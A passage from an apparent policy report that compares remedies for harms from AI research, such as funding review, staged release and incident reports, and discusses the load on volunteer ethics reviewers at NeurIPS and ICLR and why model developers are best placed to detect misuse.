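| Remedy | A harm nobody has named | A named harm nobody has acted on | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before funding | Helps if a panel member thinks of it | Helps while the funder still holds the money | Funders and the academics on the panel |
| Carrying flags over | No help | Helps | Conferences and their ethics reviewers |
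| Staged release | Helps if it appears early and somebody is looking | Helps if the developer is willing to stop | Companies that release models |
| Revised statements | Helps later readers, once somebody has noticed it | Little help | Authors, or researchers who check their work |
| Incident reports | Helps after the first cases | Helps if a regulator can respond | Companies and regulators |

Conferences already rely heavily on volunteers. Reviewers at NeurIPS flagged 265 papers in 2021 and 502 in 2023, when 396 people served as ethics reviewers, according to NeurIPS (2023). For its latest conference, NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to review up to five papers each, mainly over two weeks in July. ICLR had 1,100 flagged submissions in 2026. If each needed two ethics reviewers and each reviewer took five papers, ICLR alone would need 440 ethics reviewers. Bengio and colleagues found that reviewers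 could hardly judge a paper's ethics without reading all of it, which was a burden in the time available.

Authors could take on some of this work, but they have the least information about what happens after publication. The company that runs a model can see how people use it, limit who has access and switch it off, so it is in the best position to find unexpected harms and stop them. It also has the most to lose by reporting them, so a legal duty to report matters more for companies than for authors. If a developer publishes a model's files for anyone to download, no single company can monitor its use. It is then largely up to the people who run copies, the people those copies affect and journalists to discover new harms.
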